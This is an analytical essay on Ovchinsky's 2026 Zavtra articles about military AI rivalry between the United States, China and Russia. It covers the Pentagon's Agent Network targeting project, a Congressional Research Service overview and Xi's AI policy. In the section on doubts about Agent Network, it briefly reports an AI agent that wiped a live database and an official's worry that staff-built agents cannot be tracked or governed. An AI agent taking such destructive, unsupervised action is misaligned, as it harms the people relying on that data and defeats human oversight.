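# Elena Larina and Vladimir Ovchinsky on the military AI race between the United States, China and Russia

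## The authors, their outlets and the claim that AI decides great-power rivalry

Elena Larina and Vladimir Ovchinsky are Russian authors who have written together on artificial intelligence, crime and future war, for the Izborsky Club and the newspaper Zavtra among others. Larina has published as an analyst of future conflict, and Ovchinsky came to the subject from policing. Both write about military AI and the competition over it between the United States, China and Russia. Military AI here means any AI that armed forces use, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and autonomous weapons. The articles examined below appeared in Zavtra between July and November 2026 under Ovchinsky's name alone, so they are not evidence of Larina's views.

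Ovchinsky gives his profession as criminologist and describes himself as vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists on his author page, *Владимир Овчинский*, at the Russian opinion site Особая буква. The site's editors credit him as a retired major general of the Interior Ministry, which runs the Russian police. Between January and March 2012 they asked him to comment on the siege of the Toulouse gunman Mohammed Merah, official claims of success against militants in the Caucasus and a doubling of crimes against police officers. His interest in new technology predates the AI boom. His 191-page book *Kriminologija i biotechnologii* (2005) deals with criminology and biotechnology. This background makes him a specialist in crime but gives him no special standing on language models or on how the Pentagon buys software, and he relies on other people's reports when he writes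 about them.

### The Izborsky Club and Zavtra

The Izborsky Club is an association of conservative and patriotic Russian writers and experts. The novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded it in September 2012 and chairs it. It is named after Izborsk, a village in the Pskov region near the Estonian border, where its members first met, with the regional governor's support. The club writes analytical reports for the Russian authorities and the public. It also holds meetings around the country, and governors and a minister of culture have attended some of them. In January 2013 it issued a declaration that called on patriots to unite against liberal globalisation and to join the "red" tradition of Soviet social justice to the "white" one of Orthodox Russia. It has also published a journal since 2013, with a print run of 1,200 copies. That is too few for a mass public, so the club's main readers are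 probably officials and like-minded experts.

Prokhanov founded the newspaper Zavtra ("Tomorrow") in 1993 and is its editor-in-chief. Scholars who place it on the far right point to its mixture of ultranationalism and hostility to capitalism. It appeals to patriots who reject both Western liberalism and the Russian market reforms of the 1990s. Ovchinsky posts in both the signed author blogs and the translations section of its website.

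Contributors to the paper disagree about AI. In Bagdasaryan and Goncharov's *Опасная метафора* ("A Dangerous Metaphor"), an interview of 3 December 2026, the historian Vardan Bagdasaryan argues that artificial intelligence does not exist and that the phrase is a metaphor that attributes human traits to a machine. He worries about people, whose morals, social skills and intellect he believes are declining while everyone watches the technology.

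### How Ovchinsky writes his 2026 articles

Ovchinsky's 2026 articles consist largely of other people's text put into Russian. *Пентагон в сетях ИИ* (2026) ("The Pentagon in the Nets of AI"), posted on 3 July, combines reports from two American defence publications, Defense One and Air & Space Forces Magazine. *ИИ стал умнее людей?* (2026) ("Has AI Become Smarter than People?"), posted on 9 September, retells a Washington Post report from six days earlier. *ИИ с думой о будущем* (2026) ("AI with a Thought for the Future"), of 28 October, uses a New York Times essay by Linda Kinstler that had appeared two days earlier. *Важнейшие технологии для обороны и разведки* (2026) ("The Most Important Technologies for Defence and Intelligence"), of 20 November, is a long translation of an overview that the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of the US Congress, had issued the week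 before.

The Russian follows the English very closely and looks like machine translation with light editing. In the July article, one expert praises AI systems that apparently now read intelligence, meaning intelligence reports, but Ovchinsky's version has them reading "intellect". The same expert wants a human accountable for "the call", meaning the decision, which the Russian turns into a telephone call. Ovchinsky also spells the surname of George Dougherty, a retired US Air Force colonel, in two different ways. A more important mistake appears in the November article, where the CRS analysts discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, though definitions differ. The translation omits the word "general", so Russian readers are told that "AI systems" do not yet exist, one paragraph before a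 list of the military jobs that AI systems already do.

So a statement in one of these articles is not necessarily Ovchinsky's opinion, since he translates sources that contradict each other. In September he relayed a statement by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, that the company's new model Astra fits its definition of AGI. In November he relayed the CRS view that AGI does not exist and may never exist.

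After the CRS sentence in the November text, Ovchinsky adds in brackets that discussions on these questions are under way in the United States, and he signs the remark with his initials, "В.О." The initials imply that the surrounding text is not his own. Given what he had posted ten weeks earlier, the remark reads as a mild correction, because the CRS analysts treat the absence of AGI as a plain fact and he knows that people at OpenAI dispute it. He does not say which side he takes.

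The layout does little to distinguish original text from translation. The September piece opens with three paragraphs of narrative before Ovchinsky names the Washington Post, so a hasty reader could easily quote the first paragraph as his. That piece at least appears in Zavtra's translations section. The other three articles appear under the heading "author's blog", although about as much of their text is translated.

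He does control the choice of text, the title and perhaps the emphasis. The titles are the most telling. The Russian word "сети" means both networks and nets, so the July headline could refer either to the Pentagon building a system called Agent Network or to AI having caught the Pentagon. For September he took OpenAI's own definition of AGI, systems that are generally smarter than people, and added a question mark. The subtitle is a question about whether people are ready. October's subtitle is also a question, about whether the future can be handed to Silicon Valley. These questions convey a recognisable unease about American technology companies without asserting anything.

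The italics suggest something similar. In the July article, the Pentagon's recruitment of programmers and the promise of targeting options within seconds are in italics, but nothing is italicized in the paragraphs where outsiders doubt the technology. This is weak evidence, since an editor at Zavtra may have added the italics, and Ovchinsky kept the doubts and gave them a good deal of space. A writer who only wanted to alarm his readers would have cut them. Ovchinsky's choice of texts is no stronger evidence, since a retired general might translate what the US Congress reads about new weapons because he agrees with it or because he thinks Russians ought to know what Congress is reading.

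### The argument that AI is decisive

Russian foreign-policy writers, and not only those in the patriotic press, often hold that the leading technologies of each period have determined which states are powerful, and that AI is now the technology that counts. Ovchinsky's articles contain material for most of this argument, though in other people's words. With its steps written out, it runs as follows:

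1. AI gives armed forces abilities that a rival without it cannot match.
2. The state that leads in AI can keep its lead long enough to use it.
3. No other source of strength cancels the advantage.
4. Therefore the state that leads in AI will prevail in the rivalry between great powers.

The first step has the best support, though some of the military advantages are still prospective. In the overview that Ovchinsky translated, the CRS analysts write that AI-enabled systems can react much faster than systems that wait for an operator, cope with exponential growth in the data available for analysis, and allow new kinds of operation, such as swarming, in which uncrewed vehicles coordinate among themselves and can overwhelm an enemy's defences. The analysts add that lethal autonomous weapons, which would identify and attack a target without manual human control, could keep working when communications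 fail. They also write that such weapons are not yet in wide use, and that flaws in training data can bias AI systems in ways that would be serious in a military setting.

It is much less clear whether a leader can keep its lead. The same analysts report that the United States and its competitors are all introducing military uses of narrow AI, which performs only the task it was trained for. If every great power has the technology, what matters is how large the gap between them is and how long it lasts, which a list of uses does not measure.

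The claim depends mostly on the premise that nothing else cancels an advantage in AI. Even if one state leads in AI for years, the conclusion fails if nuclear arsenals, industrial output or the supply of soldiers count for more. The CRS overview is hard to use in defence of this premise, because AI is only one of the six technologies it covers, alongside autonomous weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed energy, biotechnology and quantum technology. The ranking of the powers also depends on which technology is compared. Russia comes out ahead of the United States on hypersonic weapons, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more and can manoeuvre in flight. The CRS analysts cite reports that Russia fielded the Avangard glide vehicle in 2019 and the Zircon missile in 2023, and they write that the United States has no hypersonic weapon in service.

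The CRS analysts also record a dispute over whether hypersonic weapons change the strategic balance. Some experts fear that short flight times and unpredictable paths raise the risk of miscalculation. Others think the effect is minimal, because China and Russia can already hit the United States with intercontinental ballistic missiles, and a salvo of those would get through American defences. Much the same reasoning applies to AI. A better targeting system or a larger swarm does not remove the other side's ability to destroy cities. Anyone arguing that AI decides great-power rivalry would have to show that it can undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding hidden missile launchers reliably enough to strike them all first. The CRS analysts do not claim this in their pages on AI.

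Kinstler raises a different doubt in the essay that Ovchinsky retold in October. She argues that the heads of the large technology companies now compete above all for the right to predict the future. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promises freedom if his company is in charge, while Sam Altman of OpenAI tells the UN Security Council that people may either share in the future or lose control of it. In both the hopeful and the frightening predictions, she observes, AI is everywhere and nobody can avoid it. The idea that AI will decide which state dominates fits this pattern and is convenient for companies that sell AI to governments. These companies may be right, but their interest in the idea makes their forecasts poor evidence for it, and it is the premise that most needs evidence.

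### Manoylo's objection

Andrei Manoylo, a professor at Moscow State University who heads a programme on information and hybrid wars, rejects this conclusion. He spoke on the radio station Govorit Moskva on 13 July 2026. Its editors ran his remarks under a headline that the university had ruled out an AI apocalypse (Говорит Москва, *В МГУ исключили риск апокалипсиса из-за развития искусственного интеллекта*, 2026), but his own claim was narrower. He said that armed forces actively use AI in combat, but that people overrate it and it is not the factor that will help anyone to win. He called it "just a tool", a system of equations that computers solve by numerical methods, and suggested that it frightens the older generation as many other things do.

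The remark about equations does little to support his case. A nuclear warhead is also a tool, and describing what something is made of does not show what it can do in a war. Bagdasaryan is thoroughly alarmed even though he, too, insists that technology is only an instrument.

Manoylo's observation about combat is better. If AI decided wars, its wide use should have decided one by now. However, he named no battles or systems in support, and he did not address another reading of the same facts. When both sides use a technology, its effects may largely offset each other, yet a side that gave it up would lose. On that reading, a great power needs AI, even though having it does not bring victory. This claim is weaker than the one Manoylo attacked and easier to defend.

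Ten days earlier, Ovchinsky had published the closest thing to a reply when he quoted Dougherty, who has written a book on robotics, AI and war. Dougherty was commenting on Agent Network, a Pentagon project in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) scan intelligence and operational data and offer commanders targeting options. He compared the change to the step from a calculator to a computer, which is faster but is useful mainly because it allows analysis on a larger scale. He argued that automation would likewise let a staff run many more assessments in parallel than human analysts could. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI is "just a tool", because it explains how a tool might change what an army can attempt.

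It does not answer the point about winning. Dougherty was describing what a system still in development ought to do, and other people in the same article doubt that agents are ready for such work. One of them, the former SAP executive Vishal Sikka, argued in July 2025 that some of the tasks people give to agents exceed what large language models can compute. That warning is now dated, since by September 2026 Ovchinsky was quoting Brockman on models that solve century-old problems in mathematics. An unnamed defence intelligence official said that units across the department are building their own agents, and that tracking how well each one performs is already a serious challenge. Better models will not remove that difficulty so easily. Dougherty himself found it notable that the Pentagon's press release gave no examples of how commanders would use the network.

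## What they report about the Pentagon's AI programmes

Ovchinsky wrote three articles on the Pentagon between June and November 2026, and Larina signed none of them. The June article covers missile stocks and drones, the July article covers recruitment and targeting software, and the November article covers the CRS overview of six technologies. The July article has the most on AI, and it follows its American sources closely enough that the texts can be compared line by line.

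### War Force

The July article opens with War Force, a campaign to recruit programmers for the Defense Department. Ovchinsky takes most of his account from Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026). The Pentagon announced the campaign on 30 June and wants to hire hundreds of young programmers for two-year terms. They will work on the department's January AI Acceleration Strategy and its other computing needs. Most of the posts are in Washington, and candidates must be able to hold a top-secret clearance.

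It is not clear how many people will join War Force. The federal personnel agency, OPM, wrote of attracting hundreds of applicants in its official announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. Reporters wrote of hundreds of hires, as in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*. War Force is part of a wider federal programme, Tech Force, which plans to take on about 1,000 people a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. A few hundred recruits would be a large share of that, but the department's workforce has also shrunk by nearly 11%, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*.

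Ovchinsky writes that Tech Force came after the Trump administration had dismissed thousands of technology staff and closed several innovation units, which the Defense One report does not mention. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*, covered the same launch and may be his source. The dismissals are useful context because, by hiring hundreds of programmers, the government may only be replacing part of what it lost.

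He also left out the perks for recruits, who according to Defense One get leadership training, networking events and "fireside chats" with chief executives. These perks make War Force look more like an early-career fellowship than a mobilisation.

### How Agent Network should work

Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting" projects that the Pentagon presented with its AI strategy in January 2026. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced the launch in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The key contractors are Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lumbra, a newer firm whose software coordinates AI systems.

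From the release and the press reports, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence and operational data reach the department's systems. Dougherty, the retired colonel whom Ovchinsky quotes, explains that some of it comes from open sources, such as news stories and online posts about militias. Air and space combat increasingly needs data from sensors as well.
2. AI agents scan these systems continuously, so nobody has to order a search each time.
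3. The agents turn what they find into clearly presented options within seconds. They can also recommend courses of action, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and speed up tasks that staff now coordinate by hand.
4. A commander decides what to do, if anything.

The department describes the output but says little about the method. Its release does not cover how the agents rank possible targets, how they indicate uncertainty, or whether a commander can see the options the software discarded.

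The Department of War says that "Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Task & Purpose that AI can either support or control the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. By the department's account, Agent Network only supports it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because software that draws up a short list has already done part of the selecting. A commander can refuse an option but cannot easily consider a target that the agents never showed. Congress was already seeking limits before the launch, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI Is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026) reported in mid-June.

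The project has a working system to build on, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gives commanders a digital map of operations. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every American combatant command was already using it in March. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official for the figure of more than 100,000 users in the department by September. It is therefore plausible that agents will reach commanders quickly, but the number of users does not indicate how accurate the options will be.

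### The doubts in the July article

Ovchinsky kept the sceptical passages of his main source, Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The most technical comes from Vishal Sikka, who starts from the time hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science which implies that, for any limit on computing steps, some solvable problems need more. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, performs a limited number of operations per token (a unit of text), however hard the task is. If a task needs more operations than the available tokens provide, the model cannot compute the answer, and Sikka concludes that it will make one up. He therefore advises extreme care wherever accuracy matters.

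Sikka's argument is sound for a fixed number of tokens, but agents can work around it. A model can do more computing by writing out more intermediate steps, and an agent can pass a calculation to ordinary software. Both methods take time, so Sikka's limit matters most for the feature the Pentagon advertises, which is producing options within seconds.

Illia Pashkov, who founded SINT Labs and edits The Agent Times, is more hopeful. He told Defense One that he had watched AI agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also cited a company whose agent wiped a live database, and warned that the danger comes from a confident agent that nobody supervises or logs.

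The unnamed defence intelligence official's warning is the most persuasive of the three, because it comes from inside the department and does not depend on what models can compute. The official, who is not directly involved in Agent Network, described great enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but expected that tracking each one would be difficult and governing them all nearly impossible.

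Later reports suggest that the number of agents is growing. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that in October the Army's cyber command had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts. In September, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force would need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators were comfortable with agents. Neither report shows that units have lost control of their agents, so the warning about losing control is still a forecast.

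### What the Russian version changed

The assurance that Agent Network neither selects nor strikes targets survives in Ovchinsky's text almost word for word. So does the Pentagon's promise of testing and oversight. Other passages did not come through as well:

| American text | Zavtra version | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Forward-deployed engineers", a software-industry title for programmers who work alongside the client | Engineers stationed at forward positions | Office jobs in Washington sound like front-line service |
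| Palantir's Maven contract | Palantir's contract "with Maven Smart Systems" | A Palantir product looks like a separate company |
| Language models "hallucinate" when a task is too complex | Models give "false alarms" | Invented content becomes a mere detection error |
| A subheading on concerns about the power and governance of agents | No subheading | The doubts begin only in the fourth paragraph |
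| The Pentagon announced Agent Network on a Thursday | It did so on 28 June, a Sunday | The date is wrong, and 25 June is more likely |

These changes have no consistent slant. They make the engineers sound more warlike than they are, but the sentence about dismissed staff makes the American effort look weaker. Careless translation explains most of the changes better than an editorial line would. The missing subheading is harder to judge, since Ovchinsky kept the headline directly above it.

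Defense One did not name the three commands that take part in Agent Network, and the matching passage in Zavtra repeats the omission. The Pentagon's own release names them. European Command is the one that faces Russia, so its involvement was arguably the fact in the release that mattered most to Ovchinsky's readers.

The title is accurate if it is read as "networks", and the subtitle, "personnel and new systems", is neutral. Read as "nets", the title goes well beyond the evidence, because Agent Network had only just started and the article contains serious doubts about it. The italics on the Pentagon's promises add to this effect, so someone who skims the page will be more impressed by the project than someone who reads to the end.

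### Missiles and drones

The United States looks much weaker in the June article. Ovchinsky posted *Трамп и Пентагон готовятся к будущим войнам* (2026) ("Trump and the Pentagon Prepare for Future Wars") on 20 June, six days after the United States and Iran announced an interim peace deal. The first half, which draws on CNN's reporting, is about an order Trump signed on 11 June. The order invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that lets the president require companies to put defence contracts first.

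The reason was a shortage of munitions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States had used at least 45% of its "precision missiles" and about half of its Patriot and THAAD interceptors. The Russian phrase may translate the name of one weapon, the Precision Strike Missile, in which case the 45% applies only to that type. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who co-wrote a report for the think tank, expected it to take one to four years to replace the munitions and several more to expand stocks to the necessary level. He saw a period of greater vulnerability in the western Pacific. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denied any crisis and accused the media of fabricating the story.

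The 45% figure and Cancian's timetable are in bold. This emphasises American weakness in June and American progress in July, which suggests that whoever added the bold type was looking for striking facts rather than promoting a fixed picture of the United States.

These numbers are also evidence against the idea that AI decides the outcome of rivalry between great powers. American forces had Maven in every combatant command, yet they used about half of their main interceptors in less than four months against a far weaker opponent. Software that finds targets faster does not increase the supply of missiles, and it may cause them to run out sooner.

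The second half of the article reports what Joseph Jewell, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology, told a Defense One conference on 16 June. Jewell admired how Ukraine had built a drone industry almost overnight and wanted the United States to learn to do the same on a larger scale. He said expensive weapons would still have a place, but hundreds or thousands of AI-controlled drones could achieve a superior effect. Many people in Ukraine now steer the drones by hand, and Jewell thought control by AI, or with its help, was the natural next step.

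The Pentagon has been moving the same way, at least in budgets and organisation. Its chief technology officer warned in June that the department might cut expensive traditional weapons to protect drones if Congress did not pass $350 billion in funding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the proposal, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo is about setting up the command, which is still a long way from having thousands of drones that fight under AI control.

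Jewell also gives smaller examples. In January the Pentagon offered companies free licences on about 500 of its tens of thousands of patents, and by mid-June it had signed 14 licences. Marines in the Pacific made shaped charges, which focus an explosion in one direction, from plastic bottles, volcanic rock, coconut shells and coffee grounds. All the charges exploded, and volcanic rock worked best. Defense One's headline mentioned the coffee grounds, but Ovchinsky kept only the part about the future of war.

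### The Congressional Research Service overview

The CRS published its overview on 13 November under a title that refers only to new technologies. Ovchinsky chose a stronger Russian title, "The Most Important Technologies for Defence and Intelligence". The CRS analysts report that senior officials believe the six technologies could matter greatly in the coming years, whereas Ovchinsky states this forecast as fact in his title.

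The analysts add superintelligence, which would exceed human abilities in most tasks, as a third category alongside narrow AI and AGI. They doubt that either AGI or superintelligence will ever exist. Ovchinsky's only signed contribution to the article, an initialled note about discussions in the United States, comes at this point. The translation omits the word "general", so the note appears to report an American debate about whether AI exists at all, and is hard to understand without the English original.

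The CRS categories leave out systems that are neither narrow AI nor AGI. Pashkov's list of what agents now do ranges from writing code and answering customers to reading intelligence. A language model that can do all of this is not narrow in the CRS sense, but it need not be AGI. Agent Network seems to be such a system, so we can infer little about what the Pentagon can build from the absence of AGI.

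The analysts report that no American or international law prohibits developing lethal autonomous weapons, although more than 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban and others prefer formal regulation or guidelines. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to comply with the law of war and with safety rules. In 2017 Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American forces, told the Senate that he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. Agent Network falls outside the CRS definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a commander makes the decision. Jewell's drones would meet that definition if AI chose their targets as well as steering them.

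The worst translation error concerns Zircon, one of Russia's best-known missiles. The article calls it a hypersonic "shaped-charge" missile system, although it uses the correct term, "cruise missile", a few lines earlier. Apparently neither Ovchinsky nor an editor at a patriotic newspaper read the passage closely, so small errors elsewhere in these articles are poor evidence of intent.

Lasers, which are also on the CRS list under directed energy, appear in both the overview and the June article. Ground forces could use them for short-range air defence and against rockets, artillery and mortars, at a low cost per shot and with almost unlimited ammunition. If they work as the analysts hope, lasers could do some of the work that interceptors do now.

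## What they report about China's AI programme

Ovchinsky posted three articles on Chinese AI in Zavtra between July and September 2026, again without Larina. China's rival in these articles is the United States, and in one of them Russia is on China's side.

*Китай строит новый глобальный порядок в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("China Is Building a New Global Order in AI"), dated 19 July, discusses Xi Jinping's speech in favour of open-source AI, which had opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai two days earlier. Xi promised to help developing countries build up their own abilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". On the eve of the conference, China had set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation of 29 countries, including Russia. Ovchinsky's subtitle is "challenging US dominance", but he also describes the speech as an obvious attempt by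 China to lead the writing of global rules.

On 21 July, in *Новые модели ИИ в США и Китае* (2026) ("New AI Models in the United States and China"), he turned to commerce. He retold a Washington Post report that American technology companies had begun switching to Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, because OpenAI and Anthropic had become expensive. Many leading Chinese models are open, so a company can download a copy, adapt it and pay mainly for the computing power to run it. Rafiq Dossani, an economist at RAND, said this was happening for the first time. (The Russian text calls Anthropic's Fable an "anthropogenic" model, meaning a man-made one, which is at least true.)

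### Xi's plan in the September article

The longest account of Chinese policy is *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* ("How Xi Jinping Plans to Conquer the Future", 26 September 2026). It retells a report that Vivian Wang published in the New York Times three days earlier, after interviewing AI researchers and entrepreneurs in Beijing and Shenzhen.

Wang begins in a technology park on former farmland, where Xi watched two robotic arms slowly thread a needle in February 2026. Hundreds of companies have opened offices there to develop advanced chips and AI models, and the city government gives them tens of millions of dollars' worth of free computing power. Xi said there that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on the most important tasks.

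Free computing power is a sensible subsidy in a country that is short of chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips, and Wang reports that China therefore lacks the computing power to train frontier models. The subsidy lets a start-up in the park use machines it could not have bought, but does not increase the supply of chips.

The article makes these sums sound more impressive than they are. Economists estimate that state funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of under $8 billion a year. Private investors in the United States put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone. These figures cover different periods, and the gap may shrink because the Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2025.

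China's population is shrinking and ageing quickly, so Xi wants intelligent robots to replace workers who retire. Poor villagers could consult digital avatars of the best city doctors. The government wants AI tools and agents to reach 90% of Chinese society by 2030, but it has not explained how it will measure this.

*Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes China's humanoid robot industry as still dependent on Nvidia's chips and software, even though the country has more industrial robots than any other and is quickly learning to make the rest of the hardware itself.

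Chinese leaders planned from the start to use AI for social control. They expected it to strengthen the Communist Party by keeping people content through economic growth and by helping the party watch them. AI could make it easier for the authorities to learn where citizens are, what they say and possibly what they feel. But AI also endangers the party. It is already displacing taxi drivers and office workers, chatbots could weaken control over information, and foreign models such as Claude Mythos could help China's enemies hack its infrastructure. Regulators have therefore imposed strict rules on what chatbots may say and banned AI companions for children, and the authorities have stopped some leading AI entrepreneurs from leaving the country.

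Wang traces the policy to a speech Xi gave in June 2014. Xi had read a forecast that robots with AI would transform the world economy and that China would be their largest market. He told the country's leading scientists that China must also be the leading producer. Pan Yunhe, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, then formed a group to work out a long-term strategy. He argued in a research paper that China's huge population supplied both data and demand. The 2017 national plan repeated parts of Pan's paper almost word for word and set the goal of world leadership by 2030.

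### How much of this concerns war

Very little of this material is about war. Ovchinsky opens by saying that Xi aims to rebuild the economy, challenge the United States and keep society under control. Weapons come up only once in the passages on the park, the money, the risks and the 2014 speech, in half a sentence about the park's exhibition hall, which displays chips for nuclear missiles alongside brain implants that might help paralysed patients to speak.

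The Russian wording suggests that the chips supply the missiles with electricity, probably because the English verb "power" was translated literally. Even a correct translation would not indicate that the chips run AI, because missiles carried guidance computers long before anyone considered putting AI in them.

The article still describes a race. Chinese leaders are sceptical of calls for a slowdown because they believe that they are behind and that agreeing to slow down now would only entrench the American lead. But they are racing for growth and technological leadership. The article is useful evidence about industrial policy, but a claim about a military race would need other sources.

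VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reached much the same view in the week of Wang's report. He describes Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use of AI, in ways they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

The Russian text alone does not show what Ovchinsky cut from Wang's report, but it does show what he emphasised. The verb in his title, "завоевать", can mean either to win or to conquer, and in his subtitle he promises that AI turns desire into reality. Wang's material is less triumphant and describes a chip shortage and a target that nobody knows how to measure. The italicised passages cover Xi's praise of China's ability to choose a direction and stick to it, his support for open models, and the rules for chatbots and entrepreneurs, all of which show a state in charge of its technology. The passages on unemployment and surveillance are in ordinary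 type, but Ovchinsky kept them, so readers of Zavtra also see material that makes China harder to admire.

### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Wang also reports that Chinese officials have hardly mentioned AGI, while many people in Washington and Silicon Valley see AI development as a race towards it. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says official interest in AGI began much earlier. The 2017 plan called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", and in October 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of the field.

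The wording doesn't support Johnson's reading of this as a commitment to general intelligence. A system generalises well if it handles cases unlike those in its training data, and even a narrow system for reading X-rays has to do that.

Chinese military writers are interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI). *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, introduces an article about AGI and warfare from the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. But the introduction also reports that most experts do not think China is pursuing AGI. They point to the government's AI+ plan of August 2025, which sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 and reads as a policy for spreading the technology. The newspaper article shows that officers are thinking about AGI, but it does not show that China has a programme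 to build it.

### What the Chinese armed forces do with AI

Danilov, Danilova and Dubrovskiy (2026), all of RUDN University in Moscow, compared American and Chinese doctrines, military organisation and weapons projects in *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*. Their study has far more on military use than Ovchinsky's September article.

Larina and Ovchinsky report that in August 2014, two months after the speech to the scientists, the Politburo discussed trends in warfare and Xi called for faster military innovation. In 2016 the PLA's Joint Staff urged the forces to use AI in planning and command. In its doctrine, the PLA now expects a move from "informationised" war, which depends on networks and data, to "intelligentised" war, in which AI will matter as much to victory as information technology does today. The PLA wants AI to connect people, weapons and command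 posts in a single "system of systems". It plans to complete most of its modernisation by 2035 and to be a "world-class" force by 2049.

Purchases give a better idea of what the PLA is doing than doctrine does. Danilov and colleagues cite an American analysis of 343 PLA equipment contracts, which found spending on AI in seven areas:

- autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
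- predictive maintenance and logistics
- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control
- automatic target recognition

The FH-97A, a drone in development, is meant to fly alongside a crewed aircraft, much as in the American "loyal wingman" projects. The makers of the YLC-2E radar advertise its advanced AI but do not disclose what the AI does. China is also developing prototypes of lethal autonomous weapons, though none yet has much AI-based autonomy.

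Their main finding is that the two countries are level in the number of weapons systems under development that use advanced technologies. This claim, made in the abstract, is much weaker than it sounds because the article contains no count of either country's systems. "Advanced technologies" also covers more than AI, and a project in development may never enter service. The evidence is ageing too, since Larina and Ovchinsky consulted most of their online sources in August 2024. They present the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as a working part of the Pentagon, although the Pentagon absorbed it into another office in 2022.

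They also write that the PLA fears a "generation gap" between its own abilities and those of the American forces. That gap is compatible with parity if the Chinese have as many projects but worse ones, but then the number of projects is a poor measure of who is ahead. Larina and Ovchinsky acknowledge that open sources mostly cover commercial AI and that nobody outside can trace which military tasks go to private firms. They do not claim to have assessed either country's real military potential.

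The comparison of how China and the United States organise the work is more useful. China brings civilian companies into military development through official channels and wants AI in every part of the PLA. This encourages experiment but risks waste and confusion. The Pentagon has favoured narrower projects, such as the analysis of drone video, which are easier to manage but harder to extend. The contrast may be fading, as Agent Network is much broader than drone video analysis. The authors are wrong to say that American doctrine rules out fully autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's directive sets conditions for them but does not ban them.

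The close ties between civilian firms and the PLA are the best reason to think Xi's industrial policy matters militarily. A city that gives chip designers free computing power may be helping a future supplier of the armed forces, though outsiders cannot trace how often this happens.

### Whether China is catching up

In August 2026 Emil Michael, the American under secretary of defence for research and engineering, spoke about the race at an event held by Breitbart, a right-wing news outlet. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks under the headline *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) ("China Could Overtake the United States in the AI Technology Race, the Pentagon Says"). The headline is stronger than the sentence quoted in the article, in which Michael said that if the United States did not lead, its military and economic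 superiority would be at risk. He did not estimate how likely this was, and he had a reason to sound worried, because the Pentagon was asking Congress for $350 billion that summer.

The Washington Post report that Ovchinsky retold in July is more informative about general capability. In it, Dossani said that China had caught up in software faster than it could before. But the American companies that switched to Chinese models did so because of rising costs, so their choice shows that the models are good enough for the work, not that they match the best American ones. According to Wang, Chinese leaders think their country is still behind.

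China is trying to catch up by adding computing power. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* describes Chinese companies that hope to overtake their American competitors and that face little of the opposition those competitors do. *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026) reports that the city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of computing power for AI in the second half of 2026. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. The planned addition is about a fifth of the 260,000 petaflops that Danilov and colleagues give for all of China in 2022, although such totals depend on the numerical precision of the calculations.

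None of this measures what an army can do. Michael Horowitz and other American specialists, cited in the RUDN paper, argue that the more a military system has in common with civilian technology, the sooner other countries can build something similar, while systems made specifically for combat may keep their advantage longer. If that is right, a lead in general models is worth little to the Pentagon unless the forces use it to build something that rivals cannot copy. The same applies to China, whose best open models are available to every other army.

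## What they want for Russia and how they frame it

Ovchinsky's 2026 articles on AI cover what other countries are doing and contain no detailed programme for Russia. He does not say which chips Russia should make, whose models its army should run or how many programmers it needs. He and Larina may have set out such a programme together elsewhere.

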